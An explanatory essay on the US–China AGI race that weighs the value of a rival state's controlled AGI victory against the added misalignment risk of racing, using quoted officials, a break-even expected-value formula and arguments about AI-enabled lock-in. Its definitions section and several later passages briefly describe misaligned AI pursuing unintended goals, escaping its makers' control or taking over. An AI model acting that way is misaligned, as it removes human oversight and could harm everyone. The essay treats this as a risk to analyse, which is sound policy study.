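# Is a Rival State's AGI Victory Worse than the Misalignment Risk of Racing?

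## Who makes this comparison, and what does it assume?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence, and since 2024 a growing part of the American debate has treated the competition as a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Those who want the United States to race argue that a world led by an authoritarian state's AGI would be bad enough to justify some extra risk of losing control of AI built in a hurry. Whether they are right depends on how bad each outcome would be and how much racing changes the odds of each.

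Everyday arguments about this comparison usually come down to two retorts. The first is that a pause would hand AGI to China. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a version of it in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), saying that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". The second is that it makes no difference who builds an AI that nobody can control. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over his fears about the technology, described the worry behind this retort in ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report: "You're building a human-level or superhuman-level mind, without understanding what it wants".

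Both retorts can be true. Who builds the first AGI matters a great deal if the builder stays in control, but hardly at all otherwise. People therefore have more reason to care which country builds it the more likely they think it is to obey its makers. The first retort also misses what most campaigners ask for. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes Pause AI, one of the most extreme campaign groups, which answers the question "what about China?" by saying it wants an international pause under a treaty that China would sign too.

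### The terms of the argument

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Many writers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because an AI that can do AI research can help build a better one, which can then do the same. They call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

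Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. Designers may specify the wrong objective. Training may also reward the right behaviour without determining why the system behaves that way, so that it acts differently outside the conditions of its training. In either case, an AI could do enormous harm without malice, for instance by using up resources that people need. A misaligned catastrophe, the outcome that critics of racing fear most, is human extinction or permanent loss of control caused by misaligned AI, whoever built it.

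Racing means giving up some caution to develop AI faster and be first. Holding back means developing AI more slowly than one could to lower the risk. Its extreme form is giving up the race altogether.

The prize in the race is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". In the forum post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase. They write of "robust military superiority" or "decisive economic and military advantage", and he takes them to mean the same thing.

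A rival victory, then, requires the rival state to have the leading AGI, keep control of it, and use it to dominate. A Chinese model that topped a benchmark would not count. Neither would a Chinese superintelligence that escaped its makers' control, which would be a misalignment catastrophe instead.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known full argument for racing appears in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins with military power. It argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade. Aschenbrenner compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition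 had a technological lead of twenty to thirty years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against Iraqi losses of 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because swarms of tiny drones and better sensors might find and disable its submarines and missile launchers. A lead of a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

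He then argues that China could win. In a decade it has added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could build the largest data centres faster. It could also steal the algorithms or the finished models from American laboratories with poor security.

Aschenbrenner argues that losing would be intolerable because it would be permanent. Dictatorships have always ended, but one with superintelligence could prevent the coups and revolts that brought down earlier ones. It could field robot police and soldiers programmed for perfect obedience and test every citizen for disloyalty. This is usually called lock-in, the state in which a regime or a set of values can no longer be displaced. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the intentions of China's leaders and that they might behave responsibly. He bases his case on their record and the size of the stakes.

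In the summary of his series, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that a failure to control superintelligence "could easily be catastrophic", but his chapter on China treats this danger as another reason to be ahead. He argues that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin for safety and would rush through the intelligence explosion. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe. He regards a safety treaty as fanciful because either side could break out of it too easily.

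This argument is clever because it turns the main objection to racing into a reason to race. It works only if racing lengthens the lead and the leader then uses that lead to proceed more cautiously. If China speeds up in response, the result could be the neck-and-neck contest that Aschenbrenner himself considers most dangerous. He gives no probability for a catastrophe or for a Chinese victory, so readers cannot tell how much risk of catastrophe he would accept to avoid a Chinese victory.

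### From a commission to the White House

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, turned the idea into a policy proposal. Its annual report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Washington Times, 2024). This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to the abilities of a competent office worker.

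Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued from history, telling Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Neither his argument nor the wording of the recommendation covers whether the winner could control the AGI it had acquired. The journalist Garrison Lovely challenged the factual premise, writing in The Obsolete Newsletter that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

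By September 2026, officials at the top of the US government were making this argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September, and several officials responded by pointing to China.

President Donald Trump gave the bluntest answer. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters the next day, adding that people were warning of "things that won't happen". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a phone call to a conference on 14 September in which he called the warnings a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reports his claim that the only guardrail required was "a strong and smart president". Because he dismissed the risk of misalignment, Trump did not weigh it against a Chinese victory. If the chance of losing control is zero,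 racing adds no risk of catastrophe and no comparison is needed. According to ABC11, he also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, which is Aschenbrenner's argument in brief.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is harder to place. In June 2026 he called China's getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, saying that if China won, "there is no day after tomorrow". He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Taken literally, this makes a Chinese victory as bad as the end of the world, so almost any gamble to prevent it would look reasonable.

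Yet Bessent did not dismiss the other danger, but held the companies responsible for it. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for them, and *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he insisted the laboratories own their risks. Liability is a sensible tool for dealing with a damaging cyberattack, but a poor one for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. By October he had moved some way towards treating the danger as one the United States and China share. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports him saying that the United States would propose such a system to China.

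Johnson, too, mentioned both dangers without weighing them against each other. He told reporters that he wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", and named independent auditors and transparency as good ideas. He also said that the companies could regulate themselves, and he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. The Reuters account contains nothing about how much risk of a runaway AI he would accept for a given edge.

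Outside government, the columnist Marc Thiessen openly ranks the two dangers. In *The AI danger that matters most* (2026), he says the real AI threat to humanity is that Americans will panic, brake, and lose to China. He draws on Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who says the country must be as careful as humanly possible but cannot slow down. To support this ranking, Thiessen argues that a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up, because the leader's AI keeps building better AI. When the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, by contrast, the United States could build more. Thiessen has a point about how hard it would be to catch up, but the same mechanism should worry anyone who doubts that the leader will stay in control, because the AI may also improve too fast for its own makers to check.

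These people mean different things by "winning". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of a sprint to AGI with a lasting prize spread through the Biden administration, and how officials under Trump partly dropped it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that victory would mean a world running on American rather than Chinese technology. If the United States lost that kind of race, it would lose money and influence, but this would not be a rival victory in the sense defined above and could not justify risking human survival.

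### Four theses

Advocates of racing tend to present their case as a single thought. Mateusz separates it into four theses, each of which one can accept or reject:

1. The theoretical thesis: it is possible to build an AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The beneficial hegemony thesis: other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first to gain such an advantage.
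3. The practical thesis: the United States can build such an AI in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
4. The race thesis: trying to build it is America's best bet for having its values dominate the future, even if rivals react with hostility.

The practical thesis is weaker than it looks, because much stronger countries have often failed to control their opponents. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. China is far closer to the United States in power than any of those opponents was. He also notes that an AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to reliably give one government control of the world. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore weaken the case for racing without reducing the fear of catastrophe.

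Only the race thesis is a claim about what to do. A person could accept the first three and still think racing is a mistake. Calling racing the best bet means comparing it with the alternatives, and an honest comparison has to include everything that racing makes more likely. Mateusz lists a loss of control, a war started by a side that fears it is about to lose, and a concentration of power at home that erodes the democracy the race was meant to protect. He adds that ending a race better off than China is not the same as ending up better off than without the race. One critic he quotes calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line.

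As worded, the race thesis tests only whether American values dominate, which makes a Chinese victory and human extinction equal failures. Suppose, for illustration, that racing brings a 50 per cent chance of a controlled American victory, a 10 per cent chance of a Chinese victory and a 40 per cent chance of a misaligned catastrophe, while holding back makes those chances 45, 45 and 10 per cent. Racing does better on the test, by 50 per cent to 45, but anyone who thinks extinction much worse than life under Chinese dominance would still choose to hold back. The test therefore also has to account for how bad a rival victory would be compared with a catastrophe.

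### Three claims that people run together

Much of the rhetoric about the AGI race conflates three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a rival's victory would be bad. Aschenbrenner's description of a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow supports this claim well, and few critics of racing deny it.

A stronger claim is that a rival victory would be worse than a victory by one's own side. This claim requires an argument about both winners, but its advocates usually argue about only one. *China won't win the AI race*, a forum post, grants that Chinese dominance would probably make the world more authoritarian, but asks whether dominance by someone else would make it less so. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that it will be difficult for anyone to resist using such power to crush dissent, and he puts his hope in American constitutional tradition. The answer also depends on who is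 judging, since a strategist in Beijing could make Aschenbrenner's argument with the countries swapped. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told the state-run *Global Times* that Americans assume others will do to them "what they would do to others" (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

The strongest claim is that a rival victory would be so much worse than one's own that preventing it justifies the added risk of racing. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" supports only the weaker claims, though it sounds like this one, because it describes how bad losing would be and leaves out the risks of trying to win. Anyone defending the strongest claim has to state how much worse a rival victory would be, how much less likely racing makes it, how much racing adds to the chance of a catastrophe, and how bad that catastrophe would be. The first, second and fourth quantities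 are enough to calculate a break-even risk, the added chance of catastrophe at which racing and holding back are equally good. None of the officials who invoked China in their arguments in September 2026 put a figure on any of the four quantities.

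## When would racing be the better bet?

The four quantities can be combined in an expected value calculation, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The three outcomes that matter are that one's own side wins the race and controls its AGI, that the rival wins and controls its AGI, and that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

### Deriving the break-even risk

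If victory by one's own side has the value 1 and a misaligned catastrophe the value 0, a rival victory has some value v on the same scale. Someone who sets v at 0.8 is indifferent between a guaranteed rival victory and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of victory for their own side and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. It does not matter who wins if v is 1, and a rival victory is as bad as the catastrophe if v is 0, which is Bessent's position taken literally.

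The choice of v also depends on whose interests count. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) separates the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that it is morally right. An American who counts only American interests will probably choose a lower v than one who counts everyone's.

Let m be the chance of catastrophe if one's own side holds back, and m + d the chance if it races, so d is the risk racing adds. m is not zero, because slower development can still go wrong and the rival can also cause a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, one of the two sides wins. One's own side then has a chance q of winning if it held back and p if it raced.

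Racing avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − m − d. In that case one's own side wins with probability p, which is worth 1, and the rival wins with probability 1 − p, which is worth v. The same reasoning applies to holding back:

Expected value of racing = (1 − m − d)(p + (1 − p)v)

Expected value of holding back = (1 − m)(q + (1 − q)v)

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives the advantage of racing:

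Advantage of racing = (1 − m)(p − q)(1 − v) − d(p + (1 − p)v)

The part before the minus sign is the rival term. It takes the loss from a rival victory, 1 − v, and multiplies it by p − q, the amount by which racing makes that loss less likely. The factor 1 − m is there because it matters who wins only if there is no catastrophe. The part after the minus sign is the misalignment term, the added risk multiplied by the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Setting the two terms equal gives the break-even risk:

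d* = (1 − m)(p − q)(1 − v) / (p + (1 − p)v)

Racing is the better bet only if d is below this figure. The formula works as long as the denominator is positive, which it always is when v is at least zero and p is above zero. If someone thought a rival victory was so much worse than extinction that the denominator turned negative, they would consider even the future after racing worse than extinction on average. Extra risk of catastrophe would then count in favour of racing, and there would be no break-even point.

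*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) contains the published formula closest to this one. It gives a safe win the value 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and C is the harm from losing control. On the scale used here, v = 1 − W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), v is 0.5. If the catastrophe is four times as bad, v is 0.8. W cannot exceed 1 in this model, so v never falls below zero, and the model therefore excludes the view that a rival victory is worse than extinction.

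Roussel and colleagues ask how large C must be for a state to do better by pausing. They assume that a state which pauses and wins keeps control for certain, while one which races and wins loses control 15 per cent of the time. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with low technological uncertainty, their equations give a threshold of about 1.6 (v = 0.61) if the other state pauses and about 8.9 (v = 0.90) if it races. A state that expects its rival to race must therefore consider defeat much less bad, relative to catastrophe, before pausing makes sense.

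### A worked example

Suppose holding back carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe (m = 0.10) and leaves the two sides with even chances (q = 0.5), while racing raises one's own chance to 90 per cent (p = 0.9). These numbers are illustrative, and they favour racing. At v = 0.5, the rival term is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the future put at risk is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Dividing 0.18 by 0.95 gives a break-even risk of about 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

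The table repeats the calculation for other values of v. In the last column, racing has half the effect and raises the chance of winning only to 70 per cent.

| Value of a rival victory (v) | Break-even risk if racing lifts the chance of winning from 50% to 90% | Break-even risk if racing lifts it from 50% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 19 points | 11 points |
| 0 | 40 points | 26 points |

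Even someone who thinks a rival victory is as bad as extinction should not race if racing adds more than 40 points of risk, since holding back still offers an even chance of winning. Halving the effect of racing on the chance of winning cuts the break-even risk by a little less than half, because the rival is then more likely to dominate the future, which makes that future worth less and leaves less to lose. Someone with v at 0.5 who expects racing to add 15 points of risk should race under the first assumption about who wins and hold back under the second, even though their opinion of China and fear of AI are the same in both cases.

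Pessimism about alignment also lowers the break-even risk. If m is 50 per cent instead of 10, the figure for v = 0.5 in the middle column drops from 19 points to about 10.5, because a rival victory is a smaller part of the total danger when half of all futures end in catastrophe anyway.

The same method can be applied to the earlier illustration, in which racing raised the chance of an American victory from 45 to 50 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 40 per cent. In that case, racing has the higher expected value only for people who put v below about 0.14, meaning they think a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction.

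### Three common errors

Advocates of racing often weigh the full badness of a rival victory against the added risk of catastrophe, forgetting to multiply the badness by p − q. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the claim, from an essay by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Even if that were true, we would still need to know how much a given policy reduces the risk. In the worked example with v at 0.5, leaving out p − q raises the break-even risk from 19 points to 47.

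The mistake is worse for policies that barely affect the outcome. If a policy raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent, the break-even risk at v = 0.5 is only about 1 point. An essay read aloud on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) argues that the effect of AI safety measures on the race with China is "too small to matter". In that case, dropping them would be worthwhile only if it added almost no danger.

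Critics of racing tend to make a different mistake. They use the total risk where the formula needs only the risk that racing adds. Someone who believes that AI has a 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe has not yet given a reason for their country to hold back, because 23 of those percentage points might remain if it slowed down and its rival carried on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this objection seriously and decline to say what a state should do if its opponent were certain to race. They reply that no opponent is certain to race, and that a state makes its opponent substantially less likely to race by holding back.

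The risk that racing adds also depends on the alternative. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in AI. In its baseline, the chance of global catastrophe is 80 per cent if they race, 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone at the best moment and spends the time on safety, and 6.7 per cent if both sides keep to a 24-month pause. Racing therefore adds 51 percentage points compared with the lone pause and about 73 compared with the mutual one, so only advocates of a treaty can use the larger figure.

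The risk that racing adds is sometimes close to the total risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing laboratories and assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when they race. A common rule for all three reduces that chance to 5.8 per cent, so racing adds 69 percentage points. If the assumed chance is 25 per cent, the rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent and racing adds 21 points. Racing accounts for nearly all the risk in this model because the rule binds every competitor, so these figures don't apply to a government that can restrain only its own laboratories.

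The remaining error is to assume that a rival is certain to win if one's own side holds back, which sets q to zero. In the worked example, this raises the break-even risk from 19 points to 43 at v = 0.5, and from 40 to 90 at v = 0. Holding back already carries a 10 per cent risk, so in the v = 0 case racing would be the better bet unless it made catastrophe certain.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) gives the second mover a payoff of roughly zero and no chance of control, and infers that nations will rationally prefer a slim chance of survival as first mover to the "certain doom of the follower". The inference is sound for a state that is bound to come second and would lose everything as a result, but a leader who slows down does not fall behind at once. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes.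 Ceding the race altogether may well put q near zero, but few people who want to slow down propose that.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a single risk of catastrophe for each policy, regardless of who builds AGI. But if the rival is more careless, winning the race can itself reduce the risk. If a rival's AGI had a 30 per cent chance of escaping control and one's own had a 10 per cent chance, raising one's chance of building it first from 50 to 90 per cent would cut the total risk from 20 to 12 per cent, before counting any harm done by haste. To account for the difference between builders, the formula can use a separate risk for each, weighted by that builder's chance of being first. The added risk d is then the difference between the two policies' totals, and it can be negative.

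People who favour an American lead often rely on this effect. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a forum discussion, one commenter guesses that about two fifths of the badness of a Chinese victory comes from a higher risk of AI takeover and three fifths from a worse future if no takeover happens. The commenter warns that a Chinese victory is also correlated with a close race. Some of the extra danger may therefore come from the closeness of the race and not from China. Racing would remove that part only if it widened the gap.

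The calculation also omits war, which a side that fears defeat might start. War can be added as a fourth outcome with its own value. If a major war is worth 0.4 on the scale and racing adds 10 percentage points to its probability, the break-even risk at v = 0.5 falls from 19 points to about 13.

The race may also end with nobody dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI one step ahead of its competitors may confer no decisive advantage, and that a rival could close the gap by stealing the leading model. Mateusz says such a race could settle into a long standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars that might escalate. If there is a 50 per cent chance that neither side ever dominates, whatever the policy, the rival term halves. The misalignment term hardly changes as long as the standoff is tolerable, so the break-even risk also falls by about half.

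Holding back delays the benefits of AGI, which is a reason to race. A well-controlled AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, and people who die before it arrives will miss this. Reducing the value of holding back by 2 per cent to account for delay raises the break-even risk at v = 0.5 from about 19 points to about 20. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would choose a larger reduction than someone who cares about the next thousand years.

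Comparing only two policies also leaves out any third. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. For AI, they propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory under equal control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could provide proof of how they are used, lists other forms of shared leadership, including access to each other's best models and a mutual veto over new development. It also concedes that most such arrangements require states to give up a very significant technological advantage.

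Including shared leadership in the comparison requires estimates of its value, its risk of catastrophe and the probability that the rival agrees to it. Suppose it has a value of 0.9 and a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that racing adds 10 points of risk. With v at 0.5 and the other numbers as in the worked example, the expected value is 0.76 for racing, 0.675 for holding back and 0.855 for shared leadership. Racing beats holding back. But even if the country would hold back after a failed negotiation, seeking an agreement beats racing when the chance of success exceeds about 47 per cent. If the country could instead return to racing with little ground lost, it would need much better reasons not to negotiate.

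All these versions assume that the rival's behaviour doesn't depend on what one's own side does. If the rival slows down when one's own side does, q is higher and m is lower. Two-player models are designed to work out this effect.

### Is expected value the right guide?

Expected value is easiest to defend for gambles that people repeat many times, because good and bad luck average out. The choice between racing and holding back happens once, and two of its possible results, extinction and lock-in, are permanent. Goldstein and Salib argue that countries averse to the risk of permanent domination should become less willing to race as the contest gets closer, because victory and ruin both become likely. The formula can account for this caution if people choose v by asking which gambles they would accept, as in the definition above, but not if they choose it by judging how pleasant life would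 be under each regime, because that leaves out their attitude to risk.

The formula also leaves out what a government could learn by waiting. Tan notes that the standard theory of investment favours delaying a costly and irreversible step while its results are very uncertain, because waiting can bring information. A race reduces the value of waiting, since the opportunity may be gone by the time the information arrives. But the formula treats holding back as a single decision, when a government could hold back for six months, look at the evidence and decide again.

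The hardest objection is that nobody knows how likely the catastrophic outcomes are. Economists whom Tan cites, including Martin Weitzman, argue that ordinary expected-utility calculations become unreliable under such uncertainty and that strong precaution is then warranted. Precaution alone does not settle this case, because each policy risks something irreversible. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a special rule for choosing between disasters. A person who distrusts any single figure for m, d, p or q can still compare the policies across the whole range they find believable. If racing is better throughout that range, or worse throughout it, they do not need exact numbers.

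## How bad would a world led by an authoritarian state's AGI be?

Estimating v, the value of a rival victory, requires guessing how the winning regime would treat the people in its power and how long it would last. Even a very cruel government does limited damage if it falls after forty years, so the case for a low v depends heavily on Aschenbrenner's claim that a dictatorship with superintelligence could stay in power indefinitely.

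### How AGI could keep a dictatorship in power

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) draws on the work of the political scientist Milan Svolik, who identified revolution from below and palace coups as the two main threats to the authoritarian regimes of the past 70 years. Most regimes have responded by repressing their opponents or buying them off. Both methods are expensive and rely on police, soldiers and officials who may change sides.

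AI makes repression cheaper, most obviously by automating surveillance. Without AI, a secret police force that taps a million telephones needs people to listen to them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of watching a population, and how the results are used for predictive policing, which lets the authorities act against people before they have done anything. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines a much more powerful AI that reads all the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. A revolt can begin only when people discover that others share their anger, and a government with this list would find them first. The surveillance would also improve with use, because the data it collects help companies build better AI.

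A regime also needs people who will carry out its orders. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officers sometimes arrest the ruler instead. Amodei argues that this need limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because there are often limits to how inhumane people will be. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written later in 2026, he gives the example of an automated drone army, which could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals might reject. A coup would still be possible, since somebody has to control the machines. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". But if one of those few people seized power, the country would still be a dictatorship.

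Even a ruler with a perfectly obedient army needs farmers, engineers and factory workers, and they can strike. Amodei describes the economy's need for the population as the ultimate backstop of democracy. This need also gives people some protection under dictatorships, because a government that depends on its workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how that dependence could end. If AI and robots can do almost all skilled work, a general strike would no longer threaten the government. Factories could build more factories without waiting for human labour, and industrial output might double every few years or even every few months.

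Dictators die, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that their deaths have been among the moments when opponents could topple a regime. AI systems that are hard to "kill" could keep the regime going after its leader dies. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists ageing and death among several past sources of instability, along with foreign intervention and changes in technology or society that favour new values. It argues that AGI could make institutions far more stable by preserving information, executing intentions and preventing disruption. A human successor can reinterpret the founder's ideology, as Deng Xiaoping did with Mao Zedong's. An exact digital record of the founder's wishes, applied by AI systems that do not age or grow bored with them, would leave much less room for this. *AGI and Lock-in* treats how likely anyone is to build such institutions,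 and whether it would be good to, as separate questions.

The regime is safe from foreign intervention only if it can deter or dominate every other state. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, authoritarian governments may be able to expand their industry faster than democracies because they can reinvest more of what they produce and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. If so, explosive industrial growth could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively.

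*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI would make dictatorships less secure, because AI systems may develop in ways the regime cannot predict, threats of prison or torture do not work on software, and automation will leave the regime with large numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens. The point about control is good, but a regime that loses control of its AI has suffered a misalignment catastrophe, which the formula counts separately. Redundant citizens would be a serious danger to a government that still relied on human police, but much less of one once the police were automated too. Such a regime would therefore probably be most vulnerable during the transition, when machines had taken many jobs but the police were still human.

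### The case that it would be very bad

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, applies the argument about enforcers to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Its main evidence comes from Xinjiang, where state security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human police could not have managed alone. Anthropic expects advanced AI to make such systems cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. It adds that China's exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats in other countries suppress dissent.

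The paper sets out two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster than the United States does, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. The second scenario is worrying, but it isn't a rival victory, because China is still slightly behind. Anthropic itself describes a continuing contest with no finish line. The scenario supports the claim that near-parity with China would bring more repression and less security. Concluding that v is very low requires a further argument about what a dominant China would do.

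Amodei's January essay goes further. He worries about autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda that an AI tailors to each person over years, and an AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", that could advise a government on using the other three to seize power. A country with all four could gain control of other countries as well as its own citizens, possibly creating a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He is not confident that nuclear weapons would prevent this, partly because a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment to threaten retaliation. He lists the CCP as the first threat because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance state. He lists democracies with advanced AI second.

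Amodei also describes a world in which several powers have comparable AI and none can conquer the others, but each can repress its own population almost indefinitely. He thinks this repression may even be the default outcome within China. If the Chinese government would build an AI police state at home even after losing the race, the suffering it caused there would be part of both outcomes. That suffering lowers v only if the United States would use its own victory to stop it. Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but a coalition that merely stayed ahead would leave China's 1.4 billion people under the same police state.

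Anthropic and Amodei have a commercial stake in this argument. The company competes with Chinese developers, and its business would benefit if the US government did what it asks for in its paper, which is to tighten controls on the chips those developers need, stop them from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and promote exports of American AI. Quartz described Amodei's warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital", and Transformer reports that Silicon Valley's biggest companies have promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The Decoder points to a different conflict, which is that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy in the US. Its model Claude runs in classified American networks through partners including Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track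 down migrants. Amodei admits that it is awkward for him to include AI companies in his list of threats.

None of this makes the argument wrong. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues had already set out much of the reasoning about lock-in, and readers can check its steps. Anthropic's proposed remedy calls for more caution, because the paper presents holding back Anthropic's competitors as the way to protect democracy and says little about what the United States might do with an unchallenged lead.

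### A comfortable future that falls short

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), Oscar Delaney is more hopeful about daily life under Chinese dominance but still prefers an American lead. Delaney, who is not American, wanted to know whether he supported the United States only because he has friends there. He judges a future mostly by the welfare of those who live in it, and acknowledges that a Chinese-led future looks considerably worse to people who value diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

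Delaney first argues that the persecution of minorities such as Tibetans and Uyghurs would not weigh heavily in a future with trillions of people, because the vast majority would be culturally Han Chinese. He expects that minorities would have been assimilated, perhaps brutally, or would have had little part in settling space and creating digital minds. This makes the harm look small by assuming that the minorities have mostly disappeared. It also offers little reassurance to people outside China, who make up more than four-fifths of those alive today and would be the minorities in a world that China dominated.

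Delaney also argues that a dictatorship with superintelligence might have less reason to police speech. Governments do so because they are afraid of losing power, but under such a regime everyone might know that rebellion was hopeless. Tiny drones could disable anyone who attempted serious violence, so the leaders could safely tolerate protest. Delaney acknowledges that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched, and that free speech that cannot change anything adds little to people's lives. He still tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than exists in China today.

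This assumes that repression is only a means of survival. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* suggests that the party might use AI to enforce loyalty and automate ideological conformity, perhaps better than human officials can. If its leaders value conformity for its own sake, a more secure party would have no reason to relax and would find conformity easier to enforce.

Delaney is less worried about economic stagnation. Centrally planned economies have innovated more slowly than liberal democracies, but he thinks a superintelligence could process information centrally about as well as markets do. It would also probably avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

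Delaney expects the average person in a Chinese-led future to be fairly well off. But he thinks such a future would miss most of the possible value, because the best futures may require people to keep improving their moral ideas. In recent centuries, people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations, and his impression is that most of these changes began in the West.

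Some of Delaney's evidence is weak, as he says himself. China ranked last of 24 major countries for charitable giving, at 0.03 per cent of GDP against 1.44 per cent in the United States, but the Nordic countries also ranked fairly low. Western countries seem more likely to extend moral concern to animals, though perhaps only because they have been rich for longer. Taiwan is better evidence, because it shares China's cultural heritage but, in Delaney's judgement, does much better on liberalism, pluralism and moral innovation. This suggests that the obstacle to these is the Communist Party's system of government and not Chinese culture.

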